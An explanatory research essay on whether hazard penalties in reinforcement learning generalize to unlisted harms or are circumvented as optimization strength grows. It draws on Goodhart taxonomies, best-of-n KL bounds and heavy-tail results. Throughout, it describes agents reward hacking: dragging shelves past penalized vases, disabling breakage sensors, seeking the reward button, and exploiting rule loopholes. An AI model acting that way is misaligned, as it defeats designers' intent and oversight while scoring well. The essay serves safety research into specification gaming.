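# How Optimization Strength Determines Whether Hazard Penalties Generalize or Get Circumvented

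## Hazard penalties and optimization strength

A hazard penalty is an amount that the designer of an AI agent subtracts from the agent's reward whenever a specified harmful event occurs. Designers use such penalties in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers cannot list every harmful event in advance, so it matters how the penalty affects the agent's behavior toward unlisted hazards. The agent may become careful in general, or it may keep the penalty low while causing harms that are not on the list. One hypothesis is that the outcome depends on optimization strength, meaning how thoroughly the process that produces the agent searches for high-scoring behavior. Under this hypothesis, the agent also becomes cautious about unlisted hazards when the search is weak, but not when it is strong.

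A designer might reward an office-cleaning robot for each clean room and deduct points for each broken vase and each spill, but not think about scratched floors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced this problem with a similar robot. The designer can penalize breaking a vase, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, and an indifferent agent will cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

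### The penalized objective

A policy is the agent's rule of behavior: for each situation, it gives a probability to each available action. Reward is the number the agent receives for its task as it acts, and cost is a separate number that goes up with each listed event. Write R(π) for the total task reward that a policy π can expect and C(π) for its expected listed cost. A designer who uses a penalty trains the agent to maximize

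P(π) = R(π) − λ·C(π)

where the weight λ fixes how many points of reward one unit of cost cancels. P is the proxy reward, the score that training raises. The true reward, the outcome the designer wants, also depends on unlisted harm U(π):

T(π) = R(π) − λ·C(π) − μ·U(π)

Here μ is the weight the designer would give a scratched floor if they thought of it. If the designer has chosen λ well, P and T differ only by μ·U, which is not used in training.

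Instead of giving the penalty a fixed weight, a designer can set a limit on the hazard. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to write safety requirements: maximize the reward R(π) among policies whose cost C(π) stays at or below a threshold d. The designer chooses how much breakage is tolerable, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training until the agent meets that limit. Critics, including Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this only moves the difficulty, because the designer now has to specify constraints correctly instead of rewards. Ray and colleagues respond to this concern by arguing that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. For the cleaning robot, the critics are partly right, since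 even a perfectly enforced limit on broken vases does not protect the floor.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the robot earns 10 points per room, and a shortcut past a display shelf would let it clean two more rooms an hour at the price of one broken vase. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

The penalty *generalizes* if it also reduces harm from unlisted hazards, compared with an unpenalized robot optimized equally hard. This could happen naturally if a robot learns to slow down near furniture, which protects both the vases and the floor. In this literature, generalization can also mean transfer across tasks with the same hazard, as when Ray and colleagues conjecture that a learned cost function for striking a human would carry over from one assembly task to another. Extending caution from vases to floors is different and more demanding because the hazard itself changes.

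The penalty is *circumvented* if the listed cost stays low while the agent gains reward by causing harm that the penalty does not cover. For example, the robot drags the shelf aside, scratching the floor, and earns its extra 20 points without breaking a vase. This is a form of reward hacking, which means obtaining high proxy reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Laidlaw and colleagues define the term more narrowly. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy, and the optimized policy must earn less true reward than the base policy did. A robot that cleans very well and scratches the floor a little might therefore not count as reward hacking, even though it circumvents its penalty.

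A penalty can even cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. Some agents were penalized a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards where generators kept producing new yellow patterns at random, the penalty made agents less safe toward those patterns, because destroying them brought the board closer to its starting state. The penalty covered all cells rather than a list of named hazards, so this case resembles the robot's but doesn't test it directly.

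An agent can also *accept the penalty* rather than evade it, in which case the listed cost visibly rises. At 15 points per vase, the robot's shortcut still nets 5 points an hour, so the best policy breaks a vase every hour. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release post for a set of simulated safety tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving earns more than careful driving, and OpenAI reports having seen such behavior in agents trained without constraints.

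If the penalty weight is high enough, the agent becomes inactive. In SafeLife, agents under the larger penalties tended toward inaction and never completed their goals. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes the same result with a cost limit instead of a penalty weight. As the experimenters lowered the limit, failures fell and the policy grew more conservative, until at a limit of 0.01 the agent learned nothing about its task and settled on not moving. The paper attributes this to heavy penalties early in training, which left a bias the agent could not overcome. Anyone who measured only harm would mistake this inaction for successful generalization.

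There may be no penalty weight that produces behavior between accepting the hazard and doing nothing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which the goal is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The right answer puts sin x exactly at ε. Suppose the limit is replaced with a penalty of fixed weight c, so that the goal is to minimize cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, the same as with no limit. For every c above 1, it is at x = 0, where the cost is zero and the objective is as bad as it can be. No choice of c gives the intermediate answer, because the weighted sum is concave and its minimum always falls at an end of the interval. Convex problems do not have this defect, but neural network training is rarely convex. The result of an experiment that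 tries a single weight may therefore depend more on the weight than on the agent.

An experimenter who wants to tell the four outcomes apart has to measure three quantities.

| Outcome | Task reward | Listed cost | Unlisted harm, against an unpenalized control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizes | Maintained | Low | Lower |
| Circumvented | Maintained | Low | Equal or higher |
| Accepts the penalty | Maintained | High | Can go either way |
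| Inactive | Near zero | Low | Lower, for lack of activity |

In the second row, "higher" is much stronger evidence than "equal". If the robot scratches the floor more with the penalty than without it, the penalty has shifted harm to the floor. Equal scratching may mean only that the penalty didn't affect how much the robot scratches.

### Measuring optimization strength

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define optimization power as the effective search space of policies available to an agent, and they vary it in several ways. More training steps give the algorithm more chances to find a high-scoring policy, and a larger model can represent more policies. They vary action resolution by rounding a simulated car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen increment, and a smaller increment allows maneuvers that a larger one rules out. They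 also vary how well the agent observes its surroundings.

With language models, researchers often use best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n outputs from a fixed starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Here n is itself a measure of strength. To express it on a common scale, researchers convert it into KL divergence, which measures how far an optimized policy π has moved from the policy π₀ it started as:

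KL = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an intuition for it. If optimization means sampling until an output lands in some favored subset, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that subset's probability, so a rarer subset means more optimization.

For best-of-n the usual formula is

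KL = log n − (n−1)/n

and the derivation is short. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let u be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed u, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that second distribution, which is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. For n = 16 the formula gives about 1.8 nats, equivalent in OpenAI's picture to confining the output to a subset with a 16% chance. For n = 1,000 it gives about 5.9 nats, or a subset with a chance of roughly 1 in 370. The growth is logarithmic and therefore slow: reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

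The derivation assumes that no output turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as an equality. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, the policy picks the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate enough for long passages of text, where any exact wording is very improbable, but it can greatly overstate the divergence when n is large and an agent chooses among a handful of actions.

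None of these measures substitutes for another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same proxies and found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL for the same effect. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step builds on the last, so KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behavior greatly while barely increasing KL. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score. Model size is no more reliable as a measure of optimization. Pan and colleagues caution that larger models do not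 always make more capable agents, and when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same KL in both.

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can also add up to a large change in the situations it brings about, even if the KL between action distributions stays low. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simulation in which a policy controls a diabetes patient's insulin and the proxy puts weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original in its actions, yet the patient's typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range. For a cleaning robot, the situations that can change in this way include the state of the floor.

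### The hypothesis and a fair test

Suppose we train a penalized agent and an unpenalized control at each value of one measure of optimization strength, s, keeping the task and the list of hazards fixed. Let D(s) be the penalized agent's unlisted harm minus the control's. If the hypothesis is right, D is negative at low s and rises to zero or above at high s, while the penalized agent's listed cost stays low and it still does its task. We would expect this rise because selecting on an imperfect score also selects for the score's errors (regressional Goodhart), and stronger selection reaches unusual cases where the score and the goal diverge (extremal Goodhart).

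Several results would count against the hypothesis. D might stay negative even at the highest achievable strength, which would mean that caution generalizes robustly. D might never be negative, which would mean that the penalty never generalized in the first place. D might fall as s rises, if harder training teaches a broader concept of care. Finally, if unlisted harm rises only together with the listed cost, the agent is accepting the penalty, and a higher penalty weight might fix that.

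A fair test needs hazards that the experimenter measures but keeps out of the penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley insist on this for SafeLife because teaching an agent to avoid the specific side effects being tested would be trivial, and the difficulty is that there are too many side effects to list. The test also needs several fairly closely spaced levels of optimization strength, because Pan and colleagues found that true reward sometimes drops suddenly once a model passes a certain size. With only two widely separated levels, an experimenter could miss the drop or misjudge where it occurs.

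Every level of optimization strength needs an unpenalized control, though experimenters are most tempted to leave out some of these runs. In SafeLife's baseline training runs, side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent early on because the agent was learning to focus on its goals. Without a matching control, a drop like that could be mistaken for an effect of the penalty. Controls are also needed at high optimization strength, where an unpenalized agent may do more harm as it becomes more capable. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents in their benchmark for a related reason, to show that good task performance did not by itself make an agent safe. Experimenters also need to define "equally hard" in advance, since two agents with the same number of training steps may have quite different KL divergences.

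The available evidence meets these requirements unevenly. Theory can show when a turn should happen, but under assumptions that real agents may violate. Experiments on learned reward models control optimization strength very finely, but they involve a general quality score and no named hazard. In simulated driving and games, experimenters can vary an agent's capacity, precision and training time one at a time. Work on constrained agents adds explicit costs, but often measures only the costs it constrains. Experiments that penalize language models for a named exploit are the closest to the cleaning robot example. Frontier models attract the most interest but offer the weakest grounds for causal claims, because outsiders can seldom compare them with otherwise identical models trained without the penalty.

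## Theory: why a little selection differs from a lot

A robot that breaks few vases probably scratches few floors too, because both kinds of damage depend on how fast it moves near furniture. Low harm from the hazards listed in the penalty is therefore a proxy for low total harm, and selecting robots for it should also protect the floor. Goodhart's law is the observation that such statistical relationships tend to break down once people use them for control. Training with a hazard penalty uses this relationship for control, because it compares many behaviors and favors those with high scores. Whether the floor stays protected depends on why the relationship breaks down and how much selection it takes to break it.

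### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, expanding an earlier list by Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, selection favors lucky robots. In extremal Goodhart, it reaches unusual ones. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a robot disables the sensor that detects breakage. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. For example, a manufacturer might learn about the vase test and tune its robots to pass it.

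All four mechanisms may occur while an agent is being trained. The regressional and extremal mechanisms matter most for the hypothesis because they arise from selection alone and imply different outcomes as selection gets stronger.

### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose a company tests each robot for an hour. A robot that breaks nothing in that hour may be careful, or it may have been lucky. Let X be the robot's true care, meaning the harm it avoids relative to the average robot, and let Z be its luck in the test. The company sees only the score M = X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected care of a robot with score m is

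E[X | M = m] = m · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

We can derive this by choosing k so that the remainder X − kM is uncorrelated with M. The covariance of X and M is Var(X), because Z is independent of X, and the variance of M is Var(X) + Var(Z), so k must be Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score, and the expected value of X when M = m is km.

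If both variances are 1, k is one half and M has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 robots scores about 2.5 and has true care of about 1.25. The best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so it scores about 4.6 and has true care of about 2.3. The gap between score and true care grows from 1.25 to 2.3, but true care rises too. In general, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the gain in the proxy grows in proportion to √(2 ln n) for large n, and the share of it that is also a gain in the goal stays fixed at the squared correlation between proxy and goal.

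If noise is the only problem, the company should select as hard as it can. The robots will be worse than it expects, but with less selection they would be worse still. Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normal noise, and approximately for noise confined to a narrow range. They conclude that under these conditions the goal must rise whenever the proxy does. Since the true reward in their experiments eventually fell, they attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional mechanism does not seem to be what the original law was about. This objection is fair for hazard penalties, because this kind of noise makes a penalty look more effective than it is but cannot make it backfire.

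### Extremal Goodhart

Garrabrant illustrates the extremal mechanism with a limit on what is possible. Each candidate is a point drawn from a correlated normal distribution, with its proxy score on one axis and its goal value on the other, but no point can lie beyond a certain distance from the center. With standard deviations of 1, a correlation of 0.75 and a maximum distance of 5, this limit excludes only about one point in 6,000, so the correlation looks unchanged.

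At first, selecting for a high proxy also raises the goal. The average goal peaks at about 2.5, where the proxy is a little under 4. After that, the boundary limits which candidates are available. At a proxy of 4.5, no candidate has a goal above 2.2, and at 5, the highest possible proxy, the goal is exactly zero. For the robot, the boundary might be a time limit. If it spends the whole hour guarding vases, it has no time left to take care with the floor.

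Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. In "model insufficiency", the designer uses a simplified model of the relationship between the proxy and the goal, which is accurate enough in the range where they observed it. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as the relationship between wind speed and height does above the atmospheric boundary layer.

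A change in regime can do more damage than a boundary. In the earlier example with variances of 1, the company keeps the robot with the highest test score. If one in 10,000 robots has learned to drag the display shelf out of its way, such a robot might score 8, higher than practically any other, while its true care is −10 because dragging the shelf damages the floor. (These numbers are invented.)

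| Robots compared | Chance that a shelf-dragger wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 2% | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.1 | −5.3 |

The score keeps rising, while true care peaks at around 200 robots and then collapses. The hypothesis predicts the same pattern for hazard penalties.

### Why weak selection gives little warning

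If the company compared 16 robots at a time and repeated this 100 times, it would have an 85% chance of never choosing a shelf-dragger. Its records would show that robots with better scores did less damage to floors, and every robot it had chosen would fit this pattern.

Whether a careful observer could predict an extremal failure depends on the kind of failure. Suppose that selection of strength s changes unlisted harm by −s + 0.01s³. At s = 1 the cubic term offsets only 1% of the benefit, and at s = 10 it cancels the benefit entirely. Here the model is insufficient, and very precise measurements at low strength could in principle reveal the cubic term. A change in regime may leave no such trace, because the model may be exactly correct below the threshold.

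Weak selection also limits how much harm can result. Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of any behavior by at most n, because the proxy can only pick a behavior that appears among the n draws. Expected unlisted harm is therefore at most n times that of the starting policy, however wrong the proxy is. This bound is useful for n = 16 if the starting policy is very safe, but for n = 60,000 it is too loose to help much. It doesn't imply that caution generalizes under weak selection, which still requires that robots with low penalties for listed hazards also tend to do less unlisted harm.

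*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a related pair of results Goldilocks' Law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits goes into specifying the proxy. But an agent constrained to stay close enough to choosing policies at random can still improve on current performance. The second result shows only that a suitable proxy exists, which doesn't help a designer find the safe range for a particular penalty.

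### Light and heavy tails

The shelf-dragger is a single invented exception. Several theorems describe the error more generally by its tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) both model the proxy as the goal plus an error. They analyze how well the selected candidates meet the goal as the minimum proxy score for selection rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) does the same without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

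| Source | Goal | Error | Independent? | Expected goal as selection increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Yes | Rises, then levels off |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Yes | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, tail much lighter than the error's | Heavy-tailed (subexponential) | Yes | Ends at the unselected average |
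| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, no upper limit | Tail shrinks faster than any exponential | Yes | Grows without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Normal, with more variance than the error | Normal | Not required | Grows without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential | Power law, largest where the goal is low | No | Falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why a power-law error can make further selection harmful. When such an error exceeds a threshold x, it does so by an average amount proportional to x. A candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach a high score, so if it reaches one, it tends to overshoot by more. Among the top scorers, worse candidates therefore tend to have higher scores, and further selection favors them.

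The paper calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, the correlation among top scorers fades to zero, and further selection is useless but not harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead reserve "strong" for cases in which the expected goal falls to its minimum, and they add a "benign" form in which the correlation fades but the goal keeps rising. A case in which the goal falls back to its unselected average can therefore count as strong in one paper and weak in the other.

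The tail also determines how much selection is safe. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that trouble can begin once the fraction of candidates kept is as small as √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal among all candidates. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, or roughly the best of seven. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and error are both normal, a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection keeps about one candidate in 50 billion, and even then the goal keeps rising. A designer who knows only that listed and total harm correlate at 0.99 in ordinary behavior therefore knows very little about how much optimization is safe.

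Even with heavy tails, the 14% figure doesn't always hold. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, harm began only when selecting about one candidate in four million, though by the rule of thumb it would have begun near one in 256.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers often try to limit optimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. They pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

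For example, let p = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy must produce such outputs 1% of the time, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, for at least the same gain in score. If the tail were exponential, with p = e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

If the goal is light-tailed, a policy this close to its starting point has almost the same expected goal value as the starting policy. Its proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while its true reward has hardly changed, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The proof holds even if the error depends on the goal, but it assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that reward depends only on the final state. These assumptions suit text generation much better than a robot in a busy office.

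*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a plain-language account of the result, adds that such a policy behaves like the original nearly all the time, so sampling its behavior might not expose the problem. One reader objected that outputs with such enormous rewards should be easy to spot as outliers during training. The authors agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

The theorem also shows only that these policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, and they note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. Two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also prove that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the expected goal without limit. This result is hard to reconcile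 with the falling true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that reward models' errors depend on the goal, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

The favorable result can fail if the error depends on the goal, even when the error averages zero and has a light tail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy has errors only for candidates whose goal value lies between −1 and 1. Those errors are normally distributed with variance 4. Candidates with very high proxy scores are then almost always mediocre ones with large errors, so extreme selection cannot raise the expected goal value above 1.

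### When the error is an omission

With a hazard penalty, the proxy reward P exceeds the true reward T by the weighted unlisted harm, μU. Testing each robot for longer averages out luck but not this error, because the score still omits scratched floors. The error is also part of the goal, since every scratch lowers T. The error and T could be independent only if each extra point of weighted harm came, on average, with exactly one extra point of proxy reward, so that the gain and the harm canceled out in T, and there is no reason to expect this of scratched floors.

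The effect of selection on true reward depends on how unlisted harm varies with the proxy. Let b be the average change in μU per extra point of P across the policies the search compares. Each extra point of P then changes true reward by 1 − b on average. If b is negative, selecting for P also reduces unlisted harm, and caution generalizes. If b is between 0 and 1, unlisted harm rises with P, but true reward still increases. If b is above 1, the added harm exceeds the gain in P, and true reward falls.

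If P and U are jointly normal, b is the same at every level of P, so a penalty that generalized under weak selection would also generalize under strong selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem for normal distributions covers this case. Its condition, that the goal has more variance than the error, means that b is below one half.

The hypothesis therefore requires b to change sign. A higher score has to go with less unlisted harm among ordinary policies, because the robot slows down near furniture, but with more among extreme policies, because the robot drags the shelf. This can happen only if some unlisted harm earns task reward or avoids a listed penalty, and the search is strong enough to find it. If no unlisted harm raises the score in either of these ways, the theory gives no reason to expect circumvention at any optimization strength.

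Heavy tails also matter for harms the penalty does not list. A cleaning robot's task reward is capped because there are only so many rooms, and the penalty can only lower the total. P therefore has no heavy upper tail, and the construction of Kwa and colleagues cannot inflate it. Unlisted harm has no comparable cap. Most scratches are trivial, but a short-circuited socket could burn down the building. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reason informally that if a measure has no long upper tail, very large errors must come from very bad values of the goal, so the danger depends on how heavy the goal's lower tail is. They call this reasoning somewhat speculative because their main theorems assume independence. They do prove that, with dependence, selection can drive the expected goal down without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but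 its tail is thicker where the goal is worse.

They also simulated an error that resembles an omission. In the simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, except that the measure underestimates the drift. The two had a correlation of 0.8 across the 100,000 candidate algorithms. The candidate with the highest measure scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the candidates was 56,539.

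A KL penalty restrains a policy whose proxy reward is bounded, but it restrains harmful and legitimate gains equally. The policy that maximizes P − β·KL gives each course of behavior a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(P/β). Suppose that dragging the shelf earns 20 points more than going around it. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of dragging it, relative to going around, by about 7. At β = 1, it multiplies them by about 485 million. Legitimate cleaning that earned an extra 20 points would get the same boost. Lowering β is therefore another way to increase optimization strength, and the penalty protects the floor only while β is high enough to also hold back the robot's legitimate improvement.

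*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proposes limiting how far training can raise the odds of any single action. A similar limit on complete courses of behavior would restrict even harms that nobody listed. If no course of behavior can become more than 16 times as likely, expected unlisted harm cannot exceed 16 times its starting level. Limits on single actions are much weaker over a long task because the increases multiply. An agent that can double the probability of each of ten actions can make the whole sequence 1,024 times as likely.

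## Theory: hazards left off the list

A designer who finds the robot dragging shelves might leave the search as it is and add scratched floors to the list of hazards. How much this helps can be seen in an invented example, where an agent draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. One plan in 1,000 avoids every listed hazard, scores best and causes unlisted harm. Any other plan that avoids the listed hazards also avoids the unlisted ones. The agent chooses the harmful plan whenever it is among the n drawn, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100, 63% at n = 1,000 and over 99.99% at n = 10,000. A designer who tested the agent at n = 10 would probably conclude that caution generalizes, and would conclude the opposite at n = 10,000, although the penalty and the pool of plans are the same.

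### Penalizing one plan at a time

Now suppose the designer penalizes the bad plan so heavily that the agent never chooses it. The next-best plan, which turns up once in 10,000 draws, also causes unlisted harm. So does a third plan just below it, which turns up once in 100,000.

| Plans compared | Chance of a bad choice, original penalty | After penalizing the first bad plan | After penalizing the second as well |
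|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Practically 100% | Over 99.99% | 63% |

Each new penalty moves the threshold to the next rarest plan, so the agent can compare ten times as many plans at the same risk. But this tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

The spacing in this example favors the designer. Suppose instead that the one bad plan in 1,000 is 100 variants of a single trick, each appearing once in 100,000 draws. Penalizing one variant lowers the chance of a bad choice at n = 1,000 from 63.2% to 62.9%. The penalty has to cover the whole trick to move the threshold noticeably.

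*Nearest unblocked strategy* names this problem. If a penalty excludes an agent's best plan, the next-best plan is often a near copy that falls just outside the penalty's definition. The argument depends on three conditions: the agent must be searching for whatever serves its goal, the domain must be too rich for the designer to describe every plan similar to the excluded one, and the designer must lack a complete specification of what is valuable. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a designer can check every square and confirm that none is a disguised substitute for the center. Chemistry meets it, because an agent that may not make people happy with heroin can probably find another drug that works much the same way. The problem can return after an apparent fix each time the agent gains new options.

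Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front, so the organizers changed the rules to slow such swaps. In Lenat's account, quoted in a comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new loophole involved a damaged ship sinking itself to keep the fleet agile. The case shows how many workarounds a rich domain can contain, but not how a trained agent responds to a penalty, because the organizers were changing the rules of a game rather than an agent's reward.

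### One rule or many exceptions

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* also sets out the hopeful case. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and the designer adds a rule each time. The post proposes that the robot should work out what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases of any color. Even the first rule requires some generalization, since the robot has to recognize white vases in any location and lighting.

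One commenter suggests that a neural network may generalize this way because networks tend to learn simple models that fit their data. "Avoid vases" is simpler than "avoid vases unless they are blue", so exploiting the loophole would require a more complex model. The commenter did not know whether this would still hold without limits on model capacity and optimization power, which is the condition under which the hypothesis predicts that caution fails.

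Another commenter replied that the argument backfires when the wrong rule is the simpler one. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest explanation of the data, and an agent that learned it would go after the button. *Nearest unblocked strategy* adds that people misjudge which rules are simple. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated. An agent without the human concept would have to learn that set from examples, and a few labeled poisons would not be enough.

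Simplicity affects what an agent learns first, but the reward still determines which exceptions training reinforces. If breaking blue vases saves time and carries no penalty, further training reinforces it whenever the agent happens to do it, though a generally cautious agent does it less often. If general caution makes the bad plan 100 times rarer in the plan-drawing example, the chance of a bad choice reaches 63% at 100,000 draws instead of 1,000. Caution can therefore generalize and still fail under a strong enough search. If breaking blue vases gains the robot nothing, no amount of optimization favors it.

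### Hazards that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case in which an agent always gains by sacrificing what its objective leaves out. The state of the world has L attributes, and the designer wants more of each, but the agent's proxy objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents with a constraint function that strictly increases with every attribute and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. For the cleaning robot, the attributes might be clean rooms, intact vases and an intact floor, and the limited resource would be its hour of work.

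Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. The proof is simple. If the floor were in better than the worst possible condition, the robot could take slightly less care of it and use the time saved to clean a little more. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The second theorem gives conditions under which clean rooms are not worth neglecting the floor completely. For any level of utility, full optimization eventually pushes the designer's utility below that level if the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind the paper covers, provided that the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. This condition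 is also necessary, because where it fails, it is possible to construct an incomplete proxy that an agent can optimize fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four must add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that the system starts with 2 units of revenue, 4 of engagement and about 6.3 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.6. On the most direct path to the highest proxy score, the total first rises to about 19.9, then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

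The total rises at first because revenue and engagement start out scarce, so moving a little attention to them adds more than it takes away. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resources used an attribute's sensitivity. They prove that if the proxy covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small enough improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The guarantee requires an "efficient" agent, which destroys resources only when doing so improves the proxy. Without this assumption, in the worst case, the best the designer can do is switch the agent off immediately. The theorem supports half of the hypothesis, since it shows that a little optimization is safe when the designer has listed the hazards that matter most at the margin. If the floor mattered more than the vases, even a small shift of time from the floor to the vases could do net harm.

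The opposing argument is that protecting against a hazard does not always take separate resources. The Alignment Newsletter restates one of the paper's sufficient conditions: the resources needed to improve one attribute do not depend on the levels of the others. This condition fails when hazards share a cause. Once the robot has slowed down to protect the vases, protecting the floor takes no additional time. Scratching the floor would also save no time, unless the robot found a way to hurry without breaking vases. The constraint is then no longer strictly increasing in every attribute, and the trade in the proof is unavailable.

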